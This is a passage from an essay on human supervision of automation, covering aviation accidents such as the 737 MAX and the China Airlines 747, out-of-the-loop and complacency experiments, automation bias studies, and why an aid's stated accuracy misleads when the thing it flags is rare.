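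The crews also could not easily tell that the sensor input was bad. Boeing had intended an alert to appear when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error kept it from working on most of the fleet. In its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if the nose went down unexpectedly. It had not accounted for the other warnings that the same faulty sensor would set off at the same time, which made the real cause harder to identify.

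Pilots need to know why an automatic system acts because the right response depends on the reason. When the system lowers the nose, the movement feels much the same whether the aircraft is close to stalling or a sensor has failed, but the pilot should allow it in the first case and stop it in the second.

A lost input can be as hard to notice as a false one. Sarter and Woods cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway during the final descent in their simulator. The pointer and guidance bars for that signal disappeared from the main display. Some pilots who were looking straight at the display took several minutes to notice, although the researchers did not time them exactly. People are bad at noticing that something has gone, so an explicit warning that the signal had failed would probably have worked better. Billings mentions a related accident in which an SAS DC-10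 crashed on landing at New York. Its crew either had no warning that an automatic device was working unreliably or missed the signs.

Designers have not settled how to alert crews when a source of information has degraded. In 2024 an FAA advisory committee was still calling for research on this. Modern displays merge data from many sources into one picture, so a pilot may not know which source has failed.

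### How close it is to its limits

The autopilot of the China Airlines 747 hid the effects of the failed engine until it could no longer correct for them. Rudisill reports that people call such automation "strong and silent".

In *The "problem" of automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1990) used failures of this kind to argue that the fault lay in poor feedback rather than in too much automation, which was a common complaint about aircraft at the time. He compared machines with human colleagues, who routinely keep each other informed. A co-pilot who had to turn the wheel further and further to keep the 747 level would probably have mentioned it long before the wheel reached its limit.

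Norman thought the automation of his day was at an "intermediate level of intelligence". It could take over the work but could not handle every abnormality or keep up the running commentary that people give each other. He concluded that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. He also argued that they should assume people will make errors, plan for the worst case, and build "a soft, compliant technology, not a rigid, formal one".

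His diagnosis fits the 747 and Strasbourg well. It is also practical, since an airline can change a display more easily than it can give up the autopilot. The part about intelligence is less convincing. The 747 crew did not know how much of its control the autopilot had used, and a simple gauge with no intelligence would have shown them. Greater intelligence may also bring new needs. Johnson and Vera argue in *No AI Is an Island* (2019) that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs skills for working with others.

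The 747 crew had visible signs that the autopilot was near its limits but did not take them in, which is a more basic difficulty for Norman's view. He could answer that signs nobody notices are poor feedback, but then no accident could count against his view. To be testable, his claim has to be that a particular change to a display would lead more people to notice the problem in time. Sarter and Woods's results also suggest that better feedback is not enough, because a pilot who misunderstands how a mode works can read the display correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Pilots who get little feedback also have little chance to correct such misunderstandings.

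### When more data makes things worse

Showing operators everything does not necessarily keep them informed. Designers of fighter aircraft came close to doing so, and Statler, who managed NASA's research on human factors in space exploration, writes in *Voyage to Mars* that pilots were often "drowning in data" but "starved for information". Statler's example is the F-18, whose three screens could show 675 acronyms and 177 symbols, in four sizes. The cockpit also had 73 threat, warning and caution indicators, 59 indicator lights and six warning tones.

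To use an item of data on the F-18, a pilot had to remember where it was, find the right switches, often by touch, and interpret the result, perhaps in the middle of a fight. Designers tried to relieve the pilot's eyes by adding sounds and spoken messages. Statler points out that adding a second channel, such as sound, does not double what a person can take in and may distract them at a critical moment. People under stress also attend to fewer things and tend to see and hear what they expect.

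This limits what anyone can conclude from the earlier accidents. Each one seems to justify adding another indicator, whether for the selected descent rate, the autopilot's remaining control or a sensor disagreement. But if designers added them all at the same size and brightness, the pilot would be worse off. The Strasbourg commission had a similar concern, and wondered whether the many colours on the A320's small screens had made the warning colours less effective.

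The commission also found that the A320's vertical speed needle stopped moving at 2,000 feet a minute. Above that rate, the pilot had to decode a two-digit number instead of reading the needle's angle at a glance, just when the descent rate had become dangerous. The navigation screen showed a detailed map of the aircraft's position from above but no picture of its descent. The commission asked manufacturers to study a side view that included the terrain. In that view, a flight path running into a mountain would show the pilot the mode, the descent rate and the danger together. Experiments have since tested some displays meant to make automation more transparent, with mixed effects on workload and accuracy.

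### Spacecraft and mission control

NASA met the same problems in spaceflight, where software was starting to help people detect and diagnose failures as they happened. Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, including Woods, evaluated NASA's fault-management systems in *Making intelligent systems team players* (1991) to advise the designers of such systems and their displays.

Suppose a program reports that a pump has failed. Before acting, a flight controller needs to know which readings led to the diagnosis, whether the program has ruled out a faulty sensor, and whether it is about to switch to the backup pump. If the program reports only its conclusion, the controller must repeat the diagnosis or take it on trust. The phrase "team player" describes a system built to support this kind of exchange.

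In an essay published with the pilot studies, Woods describes problems with displays in mission control and similar settings. Computers collect far more data than before, and even more when something fails. Designers put all of it behind one screen, in layers of windows and pages. Operators get lost among the pages, or see the spacecraft as if through a keyhole and miss events on pages they do not have open. Woods also complains that new tools tend to need the most attention when operators are busiest.

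Malin and colleagues gave examples of better displays, but their advice to design the user interaction together with the diagnostic software probably matters more. Statler says more bluntly that nobody can build a stand-alone intelligent system, "decorate it" with interface features and expect real cooperation. The order of work matters because a display can show only what the software makes available. If a program does not record which evidence it used, no later redesign of the screen can show it. A follow-up paper, *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, treats the user as one of the subsystems, so engineers have to plan what passes between the user and the software as they would between any two components.

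Spacecraft crews may depend on what an automatic system tells them more than pilots do. Astronauts on the way to Mars cannot ask mission control what the computer is doing during an urgent fault, because the radio delay is too long. They also cannot do without automation. Rudisill notes that it can detect an emergency and trigger an escape system faster than a crew could, and that it could help land astronauts weakened by weightlessness.

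NASA's human-rating requirements, which a spacecraft must meet before it carries astronauts, reflect both needs. Under the 2017 edition, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft's systems where the mission requires it, or where doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. They must also be able to override the automation manually, including automatic aborts and mode changes, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. A separate standard on human factors, NASA-STD-3001, requires designs that give crews the situation awareness their tasks need.

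The exception for catastrophe allows a hard limit where Billings would have preferred a soft one, but the designer must show that manual control would be fatal. The right to override also depends on the duty to inform. Pilots of the 737 MAX could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the tailplane motor. The day before the Jakarta crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after using the switches, although they didn't know MCAS existed, but the next crew did not use them.

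## How supervisors lose track of the situation

Even a good display is little use if the operator has stopped looking at it or has forgotten how to act on it. People who take over a job from a machine they have been watching are usually slower and less accurate than people who were already doing the job themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In slides from 2000, Endsley divides it into difficulty noticing that the system has failed and difficulty working out its state. The operator must then bring the system back under control, perhaps after months without practice.

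### The tasks that remain

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, gives the best-known account of why this happens. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks that cannot yet be automated. Those tasks are often hard to begin with, and they become harder once the easy ones are gone, because the easy ones kept operators informed and in practice.

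Supervisors lose attention first. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Later studies found a similar decline in people looking for network intrusions and supervising partly automated trains. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring has to be left to an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings at intervals, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

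Supervisors also get less feedback. A person who adjusts a valve by hand sees how the plant responds, and a sluggish response is an early sign of trouble. A supervisor may miss that sign, as the crew of the China Airlines 747 did. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She thought it a mistake to build machines whose performance declines gradually, though people often admire that quality in human workers.

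Meanwhile the operator's mental picture of the plant goes out of date. Experienced operators remember what they have predicted and decided, such as which tank will need attention next, rather than a list of readings, and this takes time to build up. In manually controlled plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once, like the Patriot crew in 2003, which had about one minute, must act on very little information.

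Supervisors' general knowledge of the system also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would have learned the process in a classroom without ever having to control it.

Manual skill fades when operators spend years monitoring instead of controlling a process. Skilled operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while beginners make the output swing above and below the target. A former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner, and then cannot tell whether a strange response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Correcting their own errors also adds work, at a time when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

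Bainbridge's strongest claim is that monitoring a computer's decisions can be an "impossible task". If engineers installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator cannot check its working as it goes. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and may have no good basis for that. She suggested making such computers use methods that operators can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even if this is less efficient.

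This claim is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. A pilot can see that an aircraft is descending towards a mountain without recalculating its flight path. The claim applies better to a radar operator who has no other information to check the computer's classification against.

The job can also be unpleasant because it is dull but carries heavy responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

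### When automation fails in the laboratory

Her paper was an argument with few measurements. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of it by giving students a navigation task and the help of an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. They varied how much of the task the program took over, and then made it fail. Students with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Students who had kept more control of the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. The students had no other task that could have distracted them.

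In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied whether people notice failures at all. Twenty-four adults performed three tasks at once on a computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised an automatic monitor that watched four gauges. Each ten-minute block included 16 gauge faults. The monitor usually detected a fault, showed a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

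For half the participants, the monitor's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 per cent) for some of them and nine (56.25 per cent) for the rest. For the other half, reliability switched between those two values every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the monitor was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also that they should concentrate on the other two tasks.

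In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, participants whose monitor had constant reliability caught significantly fewer of the faults that it missed. The group with varying reliability was catching over 80 per cent of these faults after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the monitor off without warning for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

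The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The groups had been equally good at detecting faults by hand, and they reacted equally fast. They also did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the varying group had not gained its advantage by neglecting its other work.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When participants had several tasks, how well they detected the automation's failures began to depend, after about 20 minutes, on whether its reliability was constant or varying. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases.

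So people may miss failures mainly because other work competes for their attention. This does not contradict the older vigilance studies, because gauge faults were frequent in these experiments and the sessions lasted only half an hour. Slow recovery from a failure is a separate problem, since it can affect even operators with nothing else to do, like Endsley and Kiris's students.

### The reliability paradox

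These findings, together with Bainbridge's argument, suggest that the more reliable a system is, the less prepared its operator will be for a rare failure. Operators of a very reliable system have little reason to check it and few chances to practise taking over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The gauge experiment supports the paradox only indirectly. In the constant group, participants whose monitor caught 87.5 per cent of faults did no worse than those whose monitor caught 56.25 per cent. Performance depended on whether reliability changed, not on how high it was. Parasuraman and his colleagues suspected that a monitor with 99 per cent reliability would still cause trouble, but they did not test one. Even their better monitor missed a fault every five minutes on average, far more often than equipment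 in service would. In practice, a system that almost never fails is also very consistent, so the finding about consistency may still apply to it.

Despite the paradox, a more reliable system can still be safer. Suppose one system fails 100 times a year and its operator, who is used to failures, catches 90 of them, so ten get through. Another system fails twice a year, and its unprepared operator catches one. Only one failure gets through, even though this operator catches 50 per cent of failures and the first catches 90 per cent. The danger is that a designer will assume the second operator also catches 90 per cent, and so expect a failure to get through once every five years instead of every year.

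*Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a workshop paper, summarises a review by Barry Strauch, who found Bainbridge's ironies of automation as valid as ever in a series of incidents, mostly in aviation. He also noted that flying had become safer overall as people learned to deal with the ironies without solving them.

### How hard the tallest trees fall

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more within a stage of a task, or if it extended to later stages, such as choosing an action. They were looking for a pattern in which more automation improves performance while it works but worsens it when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later described this pattern with the analogy "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall" in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test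 of the Lumberjack Effect*.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by amount of automation and again by result, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of conditions to see whether the one with more automation also has the higher result. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the number of pairs, with a correction for ties. If performance falls at each of three successive levels, tau is -1. If the two lower levels tie and only the highest is worse, it is -0.82.

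| Result | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | -0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | -0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | -0.24 |

The improvement in routine performance is the best-supported result. The decline after failures is statistically significant but rests on fewer experiments, and the decline in awareness only just reaches significance. Tau measures how consistently one thing falls as another rises, not how many seconds operators lose or how many more errors they make.

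The individual results vary widely. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, awareness and recovery both fell with more automation (-0.84 each). But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later experiment with 30 participants, awareness rose with more automation (+0.60) and recovery hardly changed (+0.03).

Onnasch and colleagues thought the crucial step might be from automation that analyses information to automation that also chooses what to do. Among six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau for performance after a failure was -0.90, but only two of the six had measured this, and members of the same team had run both. The team advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever recovery matters. This advice is plausible and fits the idea that making a decision oneself keeps the situation fresh in the mind, but the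 tau value gives it little support.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots worked with a computer that found and identified targets. The computer either released the weapon itself or left that to the pilot. Pilots also did a separate monitoring task by hand in both conditions, and they responded to it faster when they kept control of the weapon. Keeping a small but important part of the work may therefore have kept them more alert. The experiment did not test whether they would have recovered better from a failure.

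Short spells of automation may do little harm. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues also had people work manually for ten minutes, with one task automated for ten, and manually again for ten. They found no significant drop in performance when people returned to manual control. Ten minutes is probably too short for skill to fade, and participants knew roughly when they would have to take over, so the result is weak evidence about a crew on a long, quiet watch.

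### Students and licensed crews

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students who had just learned the task. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning counted only four experiments with other participants and found little sign of the predicted effects in them. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people performed after the automation failed, and more automation made no difference to their performance.

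Jamieson and Skraaning then looked for the pattern among licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. According to *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), situation awareness increased with more automation, and the crews handled faults no worse.

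Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant had failed while the computer assistance kept working. Software that helps crews handle faults could well improve their performance when a valve sticks, and nobody would expect them to do worse unless the software itself stopped or gave bad advice. The study also had no measure of routine performance, and eight crews per condition might be too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

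Because of the objection about the valve, the study cannot be treated as a refutation. But researchers still lack evidence that expert operators recover worse from failures of more automated systems, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. Researchers have since argued about what should count as an automation failure. Johnson (2025), writing on industrial systems, still cites the 2014 analysis as showing "clear trade-offs".

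Experts might do better than students because they know the system well enough to work out quickly what it is doing after losing track, or worse because its years of reliable service have given them more reason to trust it. Experiments on students cannot show which is true, so the averages in the table are not a reliable guide to how a missile crew would perform.

### Do the concepts explain anything?

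Some critics doubt the concepts themselves. Dekker, who had been Billings's research assistant, and the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" relabel a bad outcome without explaining it. For example, an investigator might attribute a crew's missed warning to complacency, then cite the missed warning as evidence that the crew were complacent. No finding could prove such an explanation wrong. They also objected that people stretch these terms to cover situations they were never meant for, and preferred to study what operators observably do.

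The terms "complacency" and "situation awareness" are both open to this criticism in practice. NASA's incident reporting scheme defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", which explains one vague term by another. By one classification, 58 per cent of the 26 automation-related accidents and incidents that Gawron lists involved operators being out of the loop or lacking situation awareness. Someone who already knows how an accident ended can easily find something the crew were unaware of.

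In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust as concepts that researchers can measure and test. They described situation awareness as a "continuous diagnosis of the state of the dynamic world" and distinguished it from performance. An operator can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck.

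Whether the reply succeeds depends on how researchers measure awareness. In one common method, they freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as how high the nearest aircraft is and where it will be in a minute. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Because they can freeze the simulation before anything goes wrong, the score does not depend on the outcome, and they can test whether people with low scores recover more slowly. Such a test could count against the theory. Researchers have had unwelcome results before, as in the 1999 experiment, where awareness rose with more automation.

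Other research is more open to the criticism. The 2014 analysis counted some errors, such as failing to respond when the automation gave no alert, as signs of lost awareness, so lost awareness cannot explain those errors. In the nuclear study, researchers asked crews how important various readings were. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The objection is reasonable, but Dekker and Hollnagel could reply that rejecting a measure after it gives an unwelcome result protects the concept from refutation. Agreeing on the measure before the experiment would remove that suspicion.

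Complacency can be measured in an equivalent way, by recording how often operators check each instrument, with an eye tracker or a log of the screens they open, and comparing this with how often the system's reliability makes a check worthwhile. The gauge experiments counted missed faults instead. A participant given three tasks and told to concentrate on two might miss some faults while still checking the third as often as was sensible. The comparison between groups therefore shows that steady reliability leads people to miss more faults, but it does not establish that they were checking too little.

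Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, have since applied Bainbridge's argument to their own discipline. They contend that its usual solutions (training, procedures, design and more automation) can make a problem worse. Measuring awareness more accurately would not answer that criticism, which is about whether the solutions work.

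## Why people accept wrong machine advice

Operators can watch a system closely and still act on its wrong advice. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani tested pilots in a simulated engine fire, using an electronic checklist that advised them to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of these pilots did so, although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. 25 per cent of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the automation cannot explain all the errors.

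In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported another simulator study of professional pilots who flew airliners with computerised cockpits. When a false engine-fire message appeared that no other instrument supported, most pilots shut the engine down. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared, so their own accounts are a poor guide to why they obeyed the message. More experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report.

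### The same task with and without an aid

Skitka describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, which measured how an aid changes people's vigilance. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced each event and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

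One hundred events required a response. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Twenty-three per cent followed all six, and only one student followed none.

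Even so, the students with the aid scored higher overall:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid prevented about 11 errors by its users and caused about six. If an error caused by the aid does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one, people are better off without the aid.

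### The aid as a shortcut

Mosier and Skitka argue that people use the aid as a heuristic, a rule of thumb that saves effort. On this view, people who follow wrong advice have mostly not looked at the contrary evidence, but would weigh it sensibly if they saw it.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices, and each time Skitka told them how often the computer and the gauges were right. She scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and -1 if it followed the gauges. The average score was 0.01, and most students followed the more reliable source.

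This supports the shortcut explanation, but a written question presents the contrary reading and states how reliable each source is. Real operators have to find that reading themselves, often while doing something else, and seldom know exactly how reliable each source is. The scenarios show that people can weigh a computer's advice fairly, but not whether they do so in a cockpit.

In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear reactor, students again had no general preference for the computer, but they leaned towards whichever source called for action. In the reactor scenario, the average was +0.36 (towards the computer) when the computer recommended a shutdown and -0.38 (towards the gauges) when the gauges indicated one. The aid's wrong instructions in the earlier simulator experiments had always called for action, so a preference for acting over waiting may also have caused some of the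 errors.

If people follow an aid to save effort, they should check it less when checking is harder. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 56 engineering students who supervised a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. For 42 of them, an aid diagnosed each fault, and they could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. They opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings when two were enough, 93.1 per cent when they needed three or four, and 91.1 per cent when they also had to adjust the system to see how it responded. The decline is small, but these students had been trained to check, and the aid had not yet given them a wrong diagnosis.

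In a 2017 review of research on automation bias, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera drew attention to the difficulty of checking the machine's advice. Most earlier researchers had blamed divided attention, but they found that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, typically a diagnosis that is complicated to check, such as finding cancer in a scan. In the gauge experiments of the 1990s, by contrast, people with nothing else to do caught the automation's failures very efficiently. The two findings are compatible because people can check a gauge at a glance, but checking a diagnosis may mean making it again.

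Automation bias persists even when advice is easy to check. In another study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, Lyell and others asked 120 final-year medical students to prescribe drugs using software. Wrong advice increased both omission and commission errors even in the simpler cases.

### Belief that the computer knows better

People may also follow a machine because they think it is more competent than they are. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant at the same task. A 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect decisions. Participants saw another player's record, judged how likely that player was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated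 without advice, and 44 per cent did so after receiving advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

These participants had already formed a judgement, so a failure to look does not easily explain their behaviour. But little was at stake in the game, and participants may have found the advice more persuasive because they could not check it.

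Kahn and colleagues see a similar belief in the British Post Office scandal, in which 736 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted because of a faulty accounting system. People accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. One researcher who studied the case instead called it a "gross failure of management", and a belief that computers are infallible is probably only part of the explanation.

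The students in Skitka's simulator relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who felt more strongly that the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). But they reported this feeling after the flights, and the aid had in fact made its users more accurate.

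Jovchevski and colleagues report that belief in computers' superiority strongly predicted errors in Skitka's early work, where all the relevant information was easy to see. When information was harder to get, attention and effort mattered far more. The two explanations may therefore apply to different situations. An operator who has to search through three screens for contrary evidence may never find it, whatever they think of computers. If the evidence is right next to the recommendation, their opinion of computers may decide which one they believe.

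### Sharing the responsibility

People often put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An operator might likewise treat an automatic aid as a colleague and leave part of the watching to it.

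In the 1999 experiment, students who felt more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was 0.66, the highest for any belief Skitka measured. Like the other correlations, it is based on answers that 39 people gave afterwards, so they may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

A later experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all of whom had the aid. The participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, or about 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31). But the pairs missed about as many events as the people working alone, and followed about as many wrong instructions. Social loafing may explain this, or the second student in each pair, who also had 75 multiplication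 problems to work through, may have been too busy to watch the gauges.

Responsibility can also lead people to follow advice they do not believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that software could predict reoffending but preferred to use it anyway because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. To an observer, a judge who defers for this reason looks the same as one who trusts the software too much, but showing a judge who already doubts the software how often it is wrong would change little.

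Alberdi (2009) objects that terms like "over-reliance" already imply an explanation and can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. Training, for example, is a common response, but it does not address every cause of behaviour that looks over-reliant, which is a good reason to separate the causes.

### Looking without taking it in

In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid accepted that diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students in a comparison group diagnosed it correctly without an aid.

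Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other 11 had opened all of them and still followed the aid.

While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its error spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it were still checking out of routine but had stopped paying attention to what the readings meant.

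People who quickly follow wrong advice may have missed a contrary reading, or they may have noticed it and quickly dismissed it. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore asked participants, right after they had followed wrong advice, what they had checked and what the readings were. They concluded that people can make this error by checking too little, by looking without taking in what they see, or by seeing the contradiction and discounting it.

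This finding is a problem for anyone who relies on records to show that a person checked, because a log of opened screens would list those 11 students as having checked everything.

### Attention as the common factor

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. Researchers had usually studied complacency in people monitoring a machine and automation bias in people taking advice from one. In both cases, people shift their attention from the raw information to something else.

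In their model, the process begins with a person's tendency to rely on the machine, which depends on their attitudes and on how reliable and consistent the machine has been. Whether they then neglect the raw information depends on the situation, particularly how many other tasks they have. Usually the machine is right and nothing bad happens, so they conclude that checking was unnecessary and check less the next time. This continues until somebody notices the machine fail. They then trust it less and check more, and Manzey and colleagues found that failures had a stronger effect than good experience.

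The loop explains how a sensible person can come to check too little without deciding to. Each skipped check saves effort and appears to do no harm. The loop also explains why a person can check as often as before but less carefully, since their attention can fade while they keep to the routine.

Inattention explains less when a person has clearly taken in the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Emely Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first by themselves and then with an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, they gave up their own estimate for the AI's, even though they had already examined the sample and written down an answer. The change made the answer worse in 38 cases and better in 29. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

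### When it is right to defer

Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that a person who follows a machine against their own judgement is not necessarily biased. They reply with an imaginary loan officer who tentatively judges a gig worker to be creditworthy. Software rates the applicant a high risk. The officer knows that the software learned from data with too few gig workers, but follows it because it is usually accurate. They argue that if the decision proves wrong, it was biased.

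The officer does seem biased, given what they knew at the time. The outcome alone can't settle this, because good and bad decisions can each turn out either way. When a person and a machine disagree, and either mistake would be equally bad, the person should follow whichever is more likely to be right in that case. The officer compared their own judgement with the software's average accuracy, even though they had good reason to think the software was less accurate for this applicant.

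Following this rule will still produce errors. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases and a program in 90 per cent, on a yes-or-no question where one being wrong makes the other no more likely to be wrong. In 100 cases:

- both are right in 72;
- only the program is right in 18;
- only the doctor is right in eight;
- both are wrong in two.

A doctor and a program disagree in 26 cases, and the program is right in 18 of them (69 per cent). If the doctor knows nothing else about these cases, she should defer to the program every time, which cuts her total errors from 20 to 10. In eight of those 10, she will have given up a correct judgement for wrong advice. An experimenter could record all eight as commission errors, although she followed the best policy available to her. To show bias, the experimenter would have to show that the doctor could have told some of those eight cases apart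 from the 18 in which the program was right.

The pathologists' results are hard to judge for the same reason. Their changes did slightly more harm than good (38 to 29), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rejecting good advice, known as algorithm aversion, is also an error. If the doctor always trusted herself, she would make twice as many mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people become prone to algorithm aversion after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. Judging operators only by how often they accept wrong advice rewards this aversion, because an operator who rejects all advice never makes a commission error.

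In the 2004 review that defined calibrated trust, John Lee and Katrina See also described two other properties of good trust, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when differences in the machine's ability produce matching differences in trust. A person's trust has poor resolution if they trust a program equally whether it is right 60 or 95 per cent of the time. Trust is specific when it applies to a particular function or moment. For example, an operator might trust a radar's identification of aircraft less in a crowded sky.

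### Why "95 per cent accurate" misleads

The chance that a label is right also depends on how common the labelled thing is. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the tracks on an air-defence radar are hostile, where a track is the radar's record of one moving object. An aid flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks as hostile and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the friendly ones. The manufacturer can truthfully call the aid 95 per cent accurate, but only about 28 per cent of the tracks it flags are hostile.

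Suppose that 200 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, and the aid flags 190 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 friendly tracks. Of its 680 "hostile" labels, 190 are right, or about 28 per cent. An operator who accepts such a label with no other evidence will be wrong nearly three times out of four.

If *h* is the share of tracks that are hostile, the general formula is:

chance that a "hostile" label is right = 0.95*h* ÷ (0.95*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*))

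| Share of tracks that are hostile | Correct "hostile" labels per 10,000 tracks | Wrong "hostile" labels per 10,000 tracks | Chance that a "hostile" label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The aid classifies 95 per cent of all tracks correctly in every row, and only the proportion of hostile tracks changes. An operator looking at a "hostile" label, however, needs to know how often such labels are right, and that figure is 95 per cent only when half the tracks are hostile. A useless aid can even have higher overall accuracy. If 2 per cent of tracks are hostile, a program that labels every track friendly is 98 per cent accurate.

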